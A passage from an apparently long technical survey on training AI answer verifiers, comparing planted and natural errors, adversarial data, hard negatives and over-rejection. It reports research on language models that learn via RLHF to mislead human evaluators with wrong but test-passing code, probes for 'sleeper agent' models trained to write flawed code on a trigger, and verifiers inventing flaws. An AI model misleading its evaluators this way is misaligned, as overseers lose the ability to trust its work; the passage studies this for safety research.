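The team trained a reward model to predict the ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The team did not strictly enforce the rule about missed bugs, but the rule still made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and researchers to find.

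The team then tested CriticGPT on new planted bugs and on natural ones, which came from ChatGPT answers that a rater had marked down for a clear fault. Contractors preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers more than 80 per cent of the time on planted bugs and 63 per cent of the time on natural ones. The natural bugs were easier to spot and the human reviewers also did better on them, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that CriticGPT was worse at natural bugs.

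A comparison with ChatGPT is more informative. The public version had far more training than CriticGPT, so the team trained another version with about as much as CriticGPT had. On natural bugs, CriticGPT had higher precision than this version, meaning that more of its complaints were justified, and it also missed fewer serious problems. If CriticGPT had only become readier to complain, it would have missed fewer problems but had lower precision. Practice on planted bugs had apparently made it better at telling real problems from false ones in code with natural bugs.

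The transfer was incomplete, though. CriticGPT's advantage over the public ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

In automated tests graded by GPT-4, critics trained only on unedited code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. Raters who knew where a bug was agreed more often about which critique was better, so the reward model had cleaner labels to learn from. That is the suspected reason training on planted bugs helped, and it has little to do with how persuasive the bugs were.

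CriticGPT could also have learned to notice that someone had edited the code. The team trained classifiers to separate edited code from unedited code. Small classifiers struggled, and larger ones did better, but perhaps by finding the bugs. In the 10 per cent of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still pointed out the planted bug about 54 per cent of the time. A critique counted only if it described the particular bug, so spotting signs of editing would not have been enough.

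An important limitation of this test is that a person had already caught every natural bug in it. Those bugs were not very persuasive, and the persuasive ones were planted. Two smaller experiments came closer to using errors that are both natural and persuasive.

In one experiment, the critic examined ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24 per cent of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers that poorly. Most of these tasks did not involve code, so the critic's skill seems to have extended beyond its training. Some of the difference could also come from reviewers being persuaded by the critiques to give lower ratings than the answers deserved.

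In the other experiment, critiques did not significantly help contractors choose between two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run any code. The team suspected that critiques didn't help because it had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but had spent little computation on the critiques. Verifiers face the same imbalance in best-of-n selection.

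Older work on software had found a much worse failure. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev reported in 2022 that bug detectors trained on artificially inserted bugs could reach about 90 per cent accuracy on test sets built the same way, but fewer than 10 per cent of their warnings were right when they scanned real software. The researchers blamed a mismatch between artificial and real bugs, which they reduced by adding a second phase of training on real bugs.

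A similar drop could occur because real bugs are rare, even if they are no different from planted ones. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of bugs and wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound functions. It would be 90 per cent accurate on a test with equal numbers of buggy and sound functions. But if only one function in 100 has a bug, the detector gives nine correct warnings and 99 false ones per 1,000 functions, so only about 8 per cent of its warnings are right. To tell whether a skill has transferred, researchers need to compare false acceptance and false rejection rates between planted and natural test sets, because these rates do not depend on how common bugs are.

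### Persuasive errors that nobody planted

Persuasive errors can also arise from ordinary training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two small models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model according to an estimate of what people would approve. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong work.

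| Task | Source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | People's judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | General preferences between chatbot replies | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy. In the programming task, the reward imitated how human evaluators test code, and they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read, so people relied on tests instead of following the code. A contractor who edits one subtle bug into a tidy program would not produce this kind of error. A verifier trained on such edits could learn to read clear code closely but get little practice with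 code that is persuasive because it is hard to follow.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect deception with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In earlier work, a probe had detected flawed programs almost perfectly (AUC 0.993) when they came from a "sleeper agent", a model that its developers had deliberately trained to write flawed code after a trigger. On the RLHF model's programs, even an improved probe did little better than chance. Wen and colleagues conclude that methods for catching misleading models need testing on errors that nobody intended.

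That conclusion is sound for tests, but it applies less to verifiers trained on planted errors. The original probe was trained on two short exchanges about whether the model was a helpful AI, not on examples of good and bad code. It also read the activations of the model that wrote the program. A sleeper agent's activations may contain some sign that it is writing bad code on purpose, but those of a model that has only learned what people approve of may not. A verifier reads the program, which contains the bug whether or not the writer intended it.

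### Questions written to fool a model

Researchers who build question-answering datasets have worked on this problem for longer. In adversarial data collection, people write questions while a model tries to answer them, aiming for ones it gets wrong. The parallel with verifiers is loose, because the trained model answers questions instead of judging answers. But the method tests the same idea, that training on examples chosen to fool a model will make it better in general.

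*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised experiment in which different groups of workers wrote five questions about each of the same 10,000 short Wikipedia passages. One group earned a bonus for every question that fooled BERT, a language model of the time, and another wrote questions with no model involved. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group.

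The table gives results for RoBERTa, a stronger model than BERT in these tests. Each figure is the average of the published scores, and each score is the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference answer. The adversarial tests come from earlier projects in which people tried to fool a model, and the other 12 tests cover subjects from biomedicine to news.

| Training questions | Three adversarial tests | Twelve other tests |
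|---|---|---|
| 11,300 that fooled BERT | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| 11,300 written to fool BERT, successful or not | 33.5% | 42.6% |
| 11,300 ordinary questions | 24.3% | 43.9% |
| 23,100 from an existing dataset | 26.7% | 46.6% |
| The existing dataset plus those that fooled BERT | 36.9% | 42.2% |
| The existing dataset plus attempts, successful or not | 37.0% | 47.0% |
| The existing dataset plus ordinary questions | 28.7% | 47.7% |

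RoBERTa's average score on adversarial tests rose by 10 points when questions that had fooled BERT were added to the existing training dataset, but its scores on the other tests fell by more than four points. BERT did significantly worse on nine of the 12 other tests when it trained on the questions that had fooled it than when it trained on ordinary ones.

The samples that included failed attempts gave RoBERTa the same gain on adversarial tests with no loss on the others. Judging by the number of questions that fooled BERT per passage, at least two-thirds of the questions in these samples had also fooled it, so a fairly small share of easier questions made a large difference. Kaushik and colleagues infer that trying to fool a model matters more than succeeding, and the scores on adversarial tests support them. On the other tests, most of the loss came from keeping only the successful attempts.

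The researchers attribute the narrower skill to the questions workers chose to ask. BERT was probably good at questions about dates and people, so workers who wanted the bonus for fooling it asked about other subjects. In one part of the data, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. Workers who were trying to fool it also asked more questions that needed arithmetic. One of the 12 other tests, DROP, relies on such questions and was itself built adversarially. On DROP, RoBERTa scored 34.1 per cent after training on questions that had fooled BERT and 24.4 per cent after training on ordinary ones. Similarly, CriticGPT overlooked kinds of error that its contractors had seldom planted.

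*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) found a more favourable result with a different design. The task was to decide whether a statement follows from a passage. Over 20 rounds, workers wrote statements to fool a model, and the researchers retrained the model between rounds. On a test set written by experts, models trained on these statements made 26 per cent fewer errors than models trained on statements written without a model to fool. The researchers attribute the gain to harder and more varied examples with fewer surface cues. One statement from round 20 reads "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", which a model can't easily judge by its wording.

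The two studies can both be right, because they differ in three ways that affect the outcome. Kaushik and colleagues kept the target model fixed, so a worker who found a weakness could keep using it, whereas retraining after each round removes old weaknesses and forces workers to look for new ones. Retraining also makes the collected examples more varied, while the fixed target made them narrower. Finally, the 20-round study used a small number of passages and tested models on new statements about them, while Kaushik and colleagues tested on datasets from other sources. Many rounds can therefore cover one small area thoroughly, but the favourable result does not show that the skill would carry over to new material. The 20-round study describes its setting as a manageable stand-in for a much larger collection effort.

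Training a verifier on a single round of errors that fool the current model looks like the riskiest design, though it also takes the fewest resources. Training on a fixed set of persuasive errors is effectively the same design.

### From easier problems to harder ones

In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) trained verifiers only on natural errors, of varying difficulty. The study therefore tests whether skill transfers between kinds of natural error, which is arguably easier than transfer from planted errors to natural ones.

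Problems counted as easy if their reference solution had one step, medium if it had two or three, and hard if it had four or more. A model with 7 billion parameters wrote 16 solutions to each problem. The system chose an answer by majority vote or by a vote that gave more weight to solutions with higher verifier scores.

| Voting method | Hard problems | Easy and medium problems |
|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 42.9% | 67.4% |
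| Weighted by a verifier trained on easy and medium problems | 46.2% | 71.0% |
| Weighted by a verifier trained on all three levels | 53.4% | 69.8% |

On hard problems, the verifier trained only on easier ones gained 3.3 percentage points over plain majority voting, and the verifier trained on the mixture gained 10.5. The hard test has 184 problems, so these gains are about 6 and 19 problems. The smaller gain comes from a single training run and could partly be luck.

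The mixture also contained more data, which might explain some of its advantage. But a verifier trained only on hard problems did about as well on the hard test, so the kind of data probably mattered more than the amount. That verifier lost accuracy on the easier problems, so skill transferred poorly in both directions.

Even the mixed training did not fully carry over to a new set of hard problems, most of which an existing geometry solver had failed to solve. With the same generator, weighting by the verifier added 8.3 points on the original hard test and 4.4 on the new one. The verifier had particular trouble when only one of the 16 solutions had the right answer. It gave that solution the top score 14.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 6.25 per cent expected by chance.

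Yue and Qu then tried to fix the verifier by training it on some of the new problems. The best version gained 4.9 points (four problems) on 81 held-out problems from the new set but lost 9.2 points on the original hard test. When three-quarters of the training data came from the older problems, the gain remained and the loss shrank to 3.8 points.

These verifiers may not have been learning to find flaws. Their labels depended only on the final answer, and a right answer can follow from bad reasoning. GPT-5.4 examined 195 solutions with right answers to the new problems, without knowing which answers were right, and judged that the given facts supported only 12 of the derivations. Human reviewers checked 20 of its verdicts and agreed with all of them. The count of 12 may be somewhat low, since about 12 per cent of the rejections involved details of a diagram that the text did not fully specify.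 If the training data was similar, most solutions labelled "right" contained a flaw, and the verifier had to learn something else that goes with right answers. What it learned from easy problems might then be of little use on hard ones.

### When the generator improves

Errors also change when a better model writes the solutions. *Variation in Verification* showed this using Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, a general-purpose model that the researchers prompted to check answers, with no special training. The verifier rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 17 per cent of those from Qwen3-32B. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used only problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake.

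Some of the answers marked wrong could have been right, especially for the stronger generator, which produces more right answers that could be mislabelled. But mislabelling can't account for the whole fall. If the verifier still rejected 68 per cent of the stronger generator's real errors and accepted every mislabelled answer, three-quarters of the answers marked wrong would have to be right.

The better explanation is that stronger generators make fewer surface-level errors. When a strong generator makes an early mistake, such as missing a case, the rest of its solution tends to be consistent with that mistake, so there is no contradiction to reveal it. The rejection rate also fell for nearly all of the other verifiers, including a much larger one with 235 billion parameters.

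The verifiers also accepted more right answers from strong generators, at rates approaching 100 per cent, which suggests that they were partly becoming more lenient. Suppose a verifier accepted 85 per cent of the weaker model's right answers and 98 per cent of the stronger model's. Its sensitivity $d'$ would fall from 1.50 to 1.10, while its criterion $c$ would rise from 0.28 to 1.50. Most of the change would be a shift in the threshold toward acceptance. A developer could correct some of that shift by setting a stricter threshold for each generator, but the loss of sensitivity would remain.

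A verifier that can consult a reference answer may get worse throughout reinforcement learning as the model it is training improves. Gupta and Joshi treat this as a hypothesis because the main evidence compares different generators outside training. If it is right, persuasive errors collected from last year's model will be poor practice for checking this year's.

### What it would take to reject every false solution

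Transfer is even harder when a model can keep trying, because it can search for whatever the verifier has not practised on. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li and colleagues on judges that accepted wrong answers containing certain short strings of text. Training the judges on known strings reduced the average number of false acceptances per training run from 655 to 42. A fresh search then found new strings that worked between 9 and 31 per cent of the time.

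In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) analyse mathematically why this happens and what a stronger guarantee would require. Their verifier reads a solution one step at a time and rejects it at the first step that does not follow. They assume that a known set $H$ of candidate verifiers contains a perfect one, and ask how much data a learner needs to find a good one.

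The easiest goal is to do well on solutions drawn at random from the same source as the training data. The learner sees $m$ solutions, each with its first false step marked, and picks any candidate that agrees with every label. If

$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen verifier errs on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of new solutions. The proof is short. A candidate with a higher error rate than $\varepsilon$ has at most a $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ chance of agreeing with all $m$ labels. Multiplying this by the number of candidates limits the chance that any bad one survives. With a million candidates, an error rate of 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, the learner needs about 1,700 solutions.

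This number is small, but the guarantee is correspondingly weak because it covers only the mixture of solutions in the training data. If persuasive natural errors make up 1 per cent of that mixture and planted errors make up half, a verifier could accept every persuasive natural error and still meet the target. The guarantee also fails once a generator tries another step after a rejection, because its later attempts no longer come from the original source.

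Balcan and colleagues therefore define a "trustable" verifier, which on most problems must accept no false solution, however it was produced. This verifier learns instead from a "gold standard" source that supplies a few solutions certain to be right for each training problem. It must accept those but may reject other valid solutions. The number of training problems needed again grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but the set of possible reasoning steps has to be finite, which is a demanding condition for solutions in ordinary language.

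Often there are too many valid solutions to list, and the learner sees only one, chosen at random, for each problem. If the verifier must still reject every false solution and accept most valid ones, the amount of data it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates instead of its logarithm. A million candidates would require on the order of a million examples.

The reason is that the learner accepts a solution only if every candidate that fits the data would accept it, since any one of those candidates might be the perfect verifier. Each remaining candidate might wrongly reject only one valid solution in 1,000, but if 1,000 candidates each reject different ones, together they could reject every valid solution. So the learner has to rule out even slightly overstrict candidates, and it can do that only by seeing valid solutions that they would reject. Some sets of candidates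 have a structure that makes this easier.

Both of these stronger guarantees rely on solutions known to be right rather than on planted errors. The usual practice is almost the reverse, adding more and more convincing wrong solutions. The guarantees don't rule that practice out, since real verifiers don't learn by eliminating candidates from a list. But they suggest that a developer who wants a verifier to catch errors it has never seen should put at least as much effort into collecting varied right solutions. Even then, the guarantees cover only new solutions, not new kinds of problem, so a trustable verifier trained on easy geometry would come with no assurance about hard geometry.

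## How much right work does a suspicious verifier reject?

A verifier that rejects everything never accepts a wrong answer, so we can't judge a verifier by the wrong answers it catches without also knowing how much right work it rejects. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM passed 2.0 per cent of wrong answers and failed 39.2 per cent of right ones. The experiment behind these figures suggests that the model's training had little to do with them, although they look like a warning about making verifiers too suspicious.

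### A strict model or a strict threshold?

The figures come from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025). El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues wanted to correct reinforcement learning for a verifier's mistakes, so they first had to measure those mistakes. They took correct answers to grade-school problems, changed numbers in half of them to make them wrong, and scored all the answers with the reward model AceMath-7B-RM. The model outputs a score rather than a verdict, so they counted positive scores as acceptances and negative scores as rejections.

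A score of zero has no special meaning for this model. According to *AceMath* (2024), the developers trained it with the Bradley-Terry comparison loss, which ranks answers but doesn't set a threshold, so a cutoff at zero may fall in the middle of the right answers' scores.

Persuasive errors can't be the cause, because the developers avoided them. To keep mislabelled right answers out of the data, they had a larger reward model rank the wrong solutions to each problem and sampled from the 14 with the lowest scores, which left them with the least convincing errors.

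El Mansouri and colleagues tested a second reward model in the same way, which lets us separate discrimination from strictness. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Reward model | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 2.33 | −0.89 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | 21.6% | 32.4% | 1.24 | −0.16 |

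AceMath-7B-RM was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its threshold was much stricter. If its scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold midway between the two would accept about 12 per cent of wrong answers and reject about 12 per cent of right ones. More than two-thirds of its false rejections would then be due to the stricter threshold.

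Style may explain some of the rest. The right answers in the test were apparently the dataset's human-written solutions, while the reward model had trained on solutions written by language models. *AceMath* notes that human-written solutions are typically shorter and less detailed, so a model used to longer ones could score them too low. The 2.0 per cent probably makes the model look better than it is, since changing a number in a finished solution often leaves arithmetic that doesn't add up, which makes the error easier to catch.

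The sample may also have been small. El Mansouri and colleagues describe a test with 747 right answers and 747 wrong ones, but the second model's rates, printed as 0.2157 and 0.3235, can't come from 747 answers. All four rates match fractions with a denominator of 102. If the real number of answers was 102, the 2.0 per cent represents two wrong answers, and the 39.2 per cent has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

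### One number for both kinds of mistake

The Youden index combines the two error rates into one measure:

$$J = 1 - a - b$$

where $a$ is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and $b$ is the share of right answers that it rejects. For AceMath-7B-RM, $J = 1 - 0.020 - 0.392 = 0.588$. A perfect verifier has a $J$ of 1. One that rejects everything has a $J$ of 0, because $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1, and so does one that accepts everything or tosses a coin.

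In reinforcement learning, $J$ also measures how much more reward a model gets on average for a right answer than for a wrong one. Suppose an accepted answer earns 1 point and a rejected one earns nothing. A right answer then earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$, so the difference is $1-b-a$, or $J$. Common training methods compare each answer's reward with the average for the same problem, so only this difference matters. With AceMath-7B-RM as the verifier, the model's incentive to be right is 59 per cent of what it would be with a perfect verifier.

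Unlike the AUC, $J$ depends on the threshold. Moving AceMath-7B-RM's threshold to the midpoint would raise $J$ to about 0.76 with no further training.

$J$ weights false rejections and false acceptances equally, but they may not be equally bad in training. According to Gupta and Joshi, Rad and colleagues trained models to write programs using a reward with random errors. The results favour the stricter verifier. At a $J$ of 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

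The results with real reward models were the opposite of what $J$ predicts. El Mansouri and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B with each of two reward models. AceMath-7B-RM had the higher $J$ (0.59 against 0.46) and far fewer false acceptances, but the model trained with it scored 52.5 per cent on the test problems, compared with 64.0 per cent for the model trained with the other. A second small model, Qwen3-0.6B, showed the same order, but the gap was under two points. The error rates may not describe how the verifiers behaved during training, because those rates were measured on edited solutions, while the model in training wrote its own.

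### When every edited caption is wrong

AceMath-7B-RM wasn't trained on persuasive errors, so it can't show how such training affects a verifier's treatment of right answers. The closest controlled evidence comes from models that match pictures with captions. CLIP, the best known of them, scores how well a caption fits an image, much as a verifier scores an answer to a problem. CLIP often misses small changes. For example, it scores "blue grass" slightly higher than "brown grass" as a caption for a photograph of brown grass.

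Researchers tried to fix this by training CLIP on hard negatives, captions made wrong by a small edit. In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) also tested the resulting models on hard positives, captions with an equally small edit that keeps the meaning, such as "chestnut grass". Each image in their test has an original caption, a hard negative and a hard positive. The usual test requires a model to score the original above the hard negative, and the fuller test also requires it to score the hard positive above the hard negative.

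The table gives results for edits that replace a word or phrase. DAC-LLM, from earlier work, is a version of CLIP trained on hard negatives and on new captions written by a language model. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Passes the usual test | Passes the fuller test | Share of usual passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 24% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 44% |
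| CLIP trained on hard negatives | 73.9% | 55.7% | 25% |
| CLIP trained on hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0% | 58.0% | 16% |

DAC-LLM gained 26 points on the usual test but only two on the fuller one. It gave hard positives an average score of 0.131, slightly below the 0.134 it gave wrong captions. Its scores for the original captions also dropped, from CLIP's 0.234 to 0.160, so anyone who kept CLIP's threshold would have started rejecting unedited captions.

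Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Every edited caption in it was wrong, so a model could succeed by detecting that a caption had been edited, without learning which edits change the meaning. When they trained a model on hard positives alone, it seemed to learn that edits never matter, and it did worse than plain CLIP on the usual test.

The last two rows of the table are the fairest comparison, because the same team trained both models on the same images, and they show much milder damage. Training on hard negatives alone raised the score on the fuller test by nine points, and the share of passes lost to hard positives was almost the same as CLIP's. Among the seven models from earlier work, the researchers' measure of oversensitivity was higher than CLIP's in 10 of 14 comparisons and lower in the other four. Hard negatives can cause severe over-rejection, but the size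 of the effect depends heavily on how the model is trained.

Adding hard positives lowered the score on the usual test by five points and raised it on the fuller one by two. A language model wrote the hard positives for training and a different process produced the hard negatives, so the trained model could have learned to tell the two sources apart. But the researchers wrote the test's replacements by hand, so this is unlikely to explain the gain. The benefit was also narrow, since a model trained only on captions with swapped phrases passed the fuller test for replaced words 51.6 per cent of the time, compared with 58.0 per cent for the model trained on both swaps and replacements.

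Ordinary paraphrases didn't work as a substitute. Adding them to the training of SVLC, another model from earlier work, barely changed how often it passed the fuller test on replacements (44.5 per cent without them, 45.0 per cent with them) and lowered its score on swaps from 61.6 to 45.4 per cent. Paraphrases differ from the original in many ways at once, so a model doesn't learn from them that a small edit can be harmless.

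Later work suggests the problem persists. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that models trained on custom hard negatives lose substantial accuracy on SugarCrepe++, another test in which two correct captions must both outrank a wrong one.

### Solving the test without the picture

Some of the apparent gains from hard negatives weren't real. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined the wrong captions in existing tests, which simple programs had written by replacing, swapping or shuffling words. Many made no sense, such as "The grass is eating the horse", and others weren't grammatical. Two models given only the captions, one judging plausibility and the other grammar, beat the best CLIP models on nine of ten test tasks.

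For the replacement, ChatGPT wrote fluent, sensible but wrong captions, and people removed any that were true of the image. A program then selected examples so that the two text-only models favoured the wrong caption as often as the right one, which lowered both models' accuracy to about 50 per cent, the level of chance.

The table compares CLIP after ordinary fine-tuning with CLIP after fine-tuning on hard negatives of the same type as the test.

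| Type of edit | Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | With hard negatives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | Older style | 77.1% | 94.5% | 17.5 points |
| Replace | SugarCrepe | 84.8% | 88.3% | 3.5 points |
| Swap | Older style | 68.8% | 94.5% | 25.7 points |
| Swap | SugarCrepe | 70.8% | 76.2% | 5.4 points |

The smaller gain on replacements could partly reflect a higher starting point, but the starting points for swaps are nearly equal, and about four-fifths of the gain there still disappeared. The fine-tuned models had mostly learned to recognize machine-edited captions.

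Removing two known cues left others in place. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (2025) found that a language model could still do well on SugarCrepe without the images by choosing the caption it assigned a higher probability.

### How far this carries over to reasoning

The conditions that produced the caption results also occur in verifier training. APRM, the verifier from Juneja and colleagues' adversarial game, was trained on original correct steps and rewritten wrong ones, so it could have learned to reject correct steps just because they were reworded. In mathematics, hard positives would be correct steps rewritten by the same generator.

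The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. CLIP compresses a whole caption into one list of numbers and compares it with another list for the image, without any step-by-step reasoning. A verifier that writes an analysis can recalculate a price and check whether a reworded solution still holds. The data can also differ. The errors in a dataset such as PRM800K occur naturally, so signs of editing can't give away the label.

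Hard positives also differ between captions and solutions, because a caption has a few words to vary, but a correct solution can use a different method, skip routine steps or take an unusual route to the answer. A verifier could accept every reworded solution and still reject an unfamiliar proof. Testing for this would require correct solutions that vary in method as well as wording.

### Rejecting a proof for a flaw that isn't there

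A verifier that writes an analysis can fail right work in a way that CLIP can't, by citing a flaw that it has made up. Shao and colleagues dealt with invented flaws directly when they trained the verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2. Mathematical experts scored proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier's first reward depended only on how close it came to the experts' score:

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

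where $s$ is the experts' score and $s'$ is the verifier's. To check the analysis itself, experts also graded a set of the verifier's reports, and the team trained a second model on these grades. This "meta-verifier" judges whether the cited problems exist and whether they justify the score. The full reward multiplies the two parts together, along with a third that only checks the format:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

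The table shows what this changes, supposing that the second model gives 1 to an accurate report and 0 to an invented problem.

| Proof | Verifier's report | Score reward alone | With the second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed (0) | Score 0, real gap | 1 | 1 |
| Flawed (0) | Score 0, invented gap | 1 | 0 |
| Sound (1) | Score 1, no problem | 1 | 1 |
| Sound (1) | Score 0, invented gap | 0 | 0 |

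The score reward already punishes a verifier for inventing a flaw in a sound proof, but not for inventing one in a flawed proof. The verifier can therefore develop this habit on flawed proofs and might then carry it over to sound ones. Training data full of persuasive errors would give the verifier many more opportunities to learn it.

The average grade for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the rise is hard to interpret because the second model gave those grades and the verifier was trained to improve them. Some of the gain could come from learning what that model grades highly. The verifier's scores became no more accurate, and Shao and colleagues don't report their accuracy separately for sound and flawed proofs. The second model rated the analyses as more believable, but that doesn't show that the verifier rejected fewer sound proofs.

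The second check protects sound proofs more directly in a later stage, when the verifier labels new proofs for its own training. The verifier writes several independent analyses of each proof. When an analysis reports a problem, the second model judges that analysis several times, and it counts only if most of the judgments confirm the problem. The proof gets a low label only if enough of the harshest analyses are confirmed. If none of the reported problems is confirmed, the proof gets full marks. Unclear cases are sent to experts or dropped from the data.

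Repeated checking needs this protection because even a low rate of invented flaws adds up over many analyses. Suppose each analysis has a 5 per cent chance of inventing a flaw in a sound proof, independently of the others. The chance that 64 analyses all pass the proof is $0.95^{64}$, or about 4 per cent, so a rule that rejects a proof after any complaint would reject about 96 per cent of sound proofs. If the second check removes nine out of ten invented flaws, the rule would reject only about 27 per cent. Real mistakes are correlated, which would lower both rejection rates.

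### Checkers that reject everything

Verifiers can also over-reject without any training on persuasive errors. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write programs to check whether other agents had completed a task, such as processing a bank customer's request or fixing a bug. They then ran each program on hidden solutions that included valid alternatives, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attacks. The benchmark has 222 tasks and 4,993 test cases.

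The 19 models wrote checkers that rejected 79.2 to 96.3 per cent of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1 to 70.2 per cent of valid ones, depending on the model. GPT-6-astra had the highest Youden index, the benchmark's main score, at 62.1 per cent.

In records for nine of the models, 88 to 96 per cent of the false rejections came from checkers that had rejected every solution to their task, valid or not. Such a checker is broken rather than cautious, and its $J$ on that task is 0. When results are averaged over tasks, these checkers can make a model look suspicious in general. For example, a model's checkers might reject everything on 30 per cent of tasks, and on the rest accept 96 per cent of valid solutions and reject 92 per cent of invalid ones. On average they would accept 67 per cent of valid solutions and reject 94 per cent of invalid ones, almost exactly GPT-6-astra's results.

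In one banking task, GPT-6-astra wrote a checker with a list of permitted operations that left out a harmless query the task allowed. All nine valid solutions used the query, so the checker rejected them all. The agent had tested the checker on a solution it wrote itself, which also omitted the query. That test failed because the agent had used up its allowance for running code, but it submitted the checker anyway.

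Agents wrote these programs for single tasks, so their failures aren't evidence of how a trained verifier would err. They do show that having one error rate much higher than the other isn't evidence of any particular kind of training, and that it's useful to break false rejections down by problem. A reward model trained with the comparison loss can have a different baseline for each problem, so AceMath-7B-RM's false rejections could also be concentrated in certain problems, where hardly any right answer scores above zero.

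### When the cost is worth paying

Whether a strict verifier is worth having depends on how common right answers are and what each mistake costs. If a share $p$ of answers is right, the expected cost per answer is

$$(1-p)\,a\,C_a + p\,b\,C_b$$

where $C_a$ is the cost of accepting a wrong answer and $C_b$ the cost of rejecting a right one. AceMath-7B-RM provides two realistic settings to compare, the strict one that El Mansouri and colleagues measured (2.0 and 39.2 per cent) and the estimated midpoint (12.2 per cent for both errors).

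In the first example, a verifier screens candidate solutions to a hard problem, and one candidate in ten is right. Rejecting a right candidate only means generating more, so it has a loss of 1, while acting on a wrong one has a loss of 10. In the second example, a teacher uses the verifier to mark homework in which nine answers in ten are right. Marking a right answer wrong does about as much harm as missing a mistake, so both have a loss of 1.

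| Use | Cost per 1,000 answers, strict | Cost per 1,000 answers, midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for a solution | 219 | 1,110 |
| Marking homework | 355 | 122 |

The strict setting is five times cheaper for the search and nearly three times dearer for the homework. More generally, it is the better choice when

$$\frac{C_a}{C_b} > 2.6 \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For the search, the right-hand side is about 0.3, so the strict setting is better even if a false acceptance does only a third as much harm as a false rejection. For the homework, it is about 24, so a false acceptance would have to do more than about 24 times as much harm. Under the strict setting, the search needs about 16 candidates for every right one that passes, compared with 11 at the midpoint, but 77 per cent of the candidates that pass are right, up from 44 per cent at the midpoint.

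The search calculation assumes that each right candidate has an independent chance of passing. If the verifier rejects every solution that uses an unfamiliar method, and only that method works, generating more candidates will never help. Reinforcement learning would make the loss worse, because the model being trained would gradually stop using the method.

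## What changes to the data make finding the flaw the easier lesson?

A verifier will learn to find flaws only if doing so lowers the loss more easily than the shortcuts of distrusting a style or recognising a writer. Developers can add examples on which those shortcuts fail, though they can't dictate which rule the verifier learns.

### Four versions of one solution

The persuasive solution to the coat problem gives the wrong price in smooth, confident prose. Three other versions by the same writer are useful to pair with it. One changes the mathematics, one changes the style, and one changes both.

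| Style | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | "The shop raises the price by 25 per cent and then lowers it by 25 per cent. Since the two changes are equal in size and opposite in direction, they cancel, and the coat costs $80." | "The shop raises the price by 25 per cent and then lowers it by 25 per cent. Since the second change applies to a larger sum than the first, they do not cancel, and the coat costs $75." |
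| Plain | "ok so up 25% then down 25%. same size, opposite, so it cancels. 80" | "ok so up 25% then down 25%. second one is off a bigger number, so no cancelling. 75" |

Each comparison between these solutions defeats a different rule.

| Comparison | Correct result | Rule that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive right, persuasive wrong | The right one scores higher | Judging by style or writer, which gives both the same score |
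| Plain right, plain wrong | The right one scores higher | Accepting anything plain |
| Persuasive right, plain wrong | The right one scores higher | Distrusting the persuasive style |
| Plain right, persuasive wrong | The right one scores higher | Trusting the persuasive style |
| Both right, or both wrong | A tie | Any preference between the styles |

Comparisons can't stop a verifier from rejecting more of everything, but yes-or-no labels can, since two of the four solutions are right.

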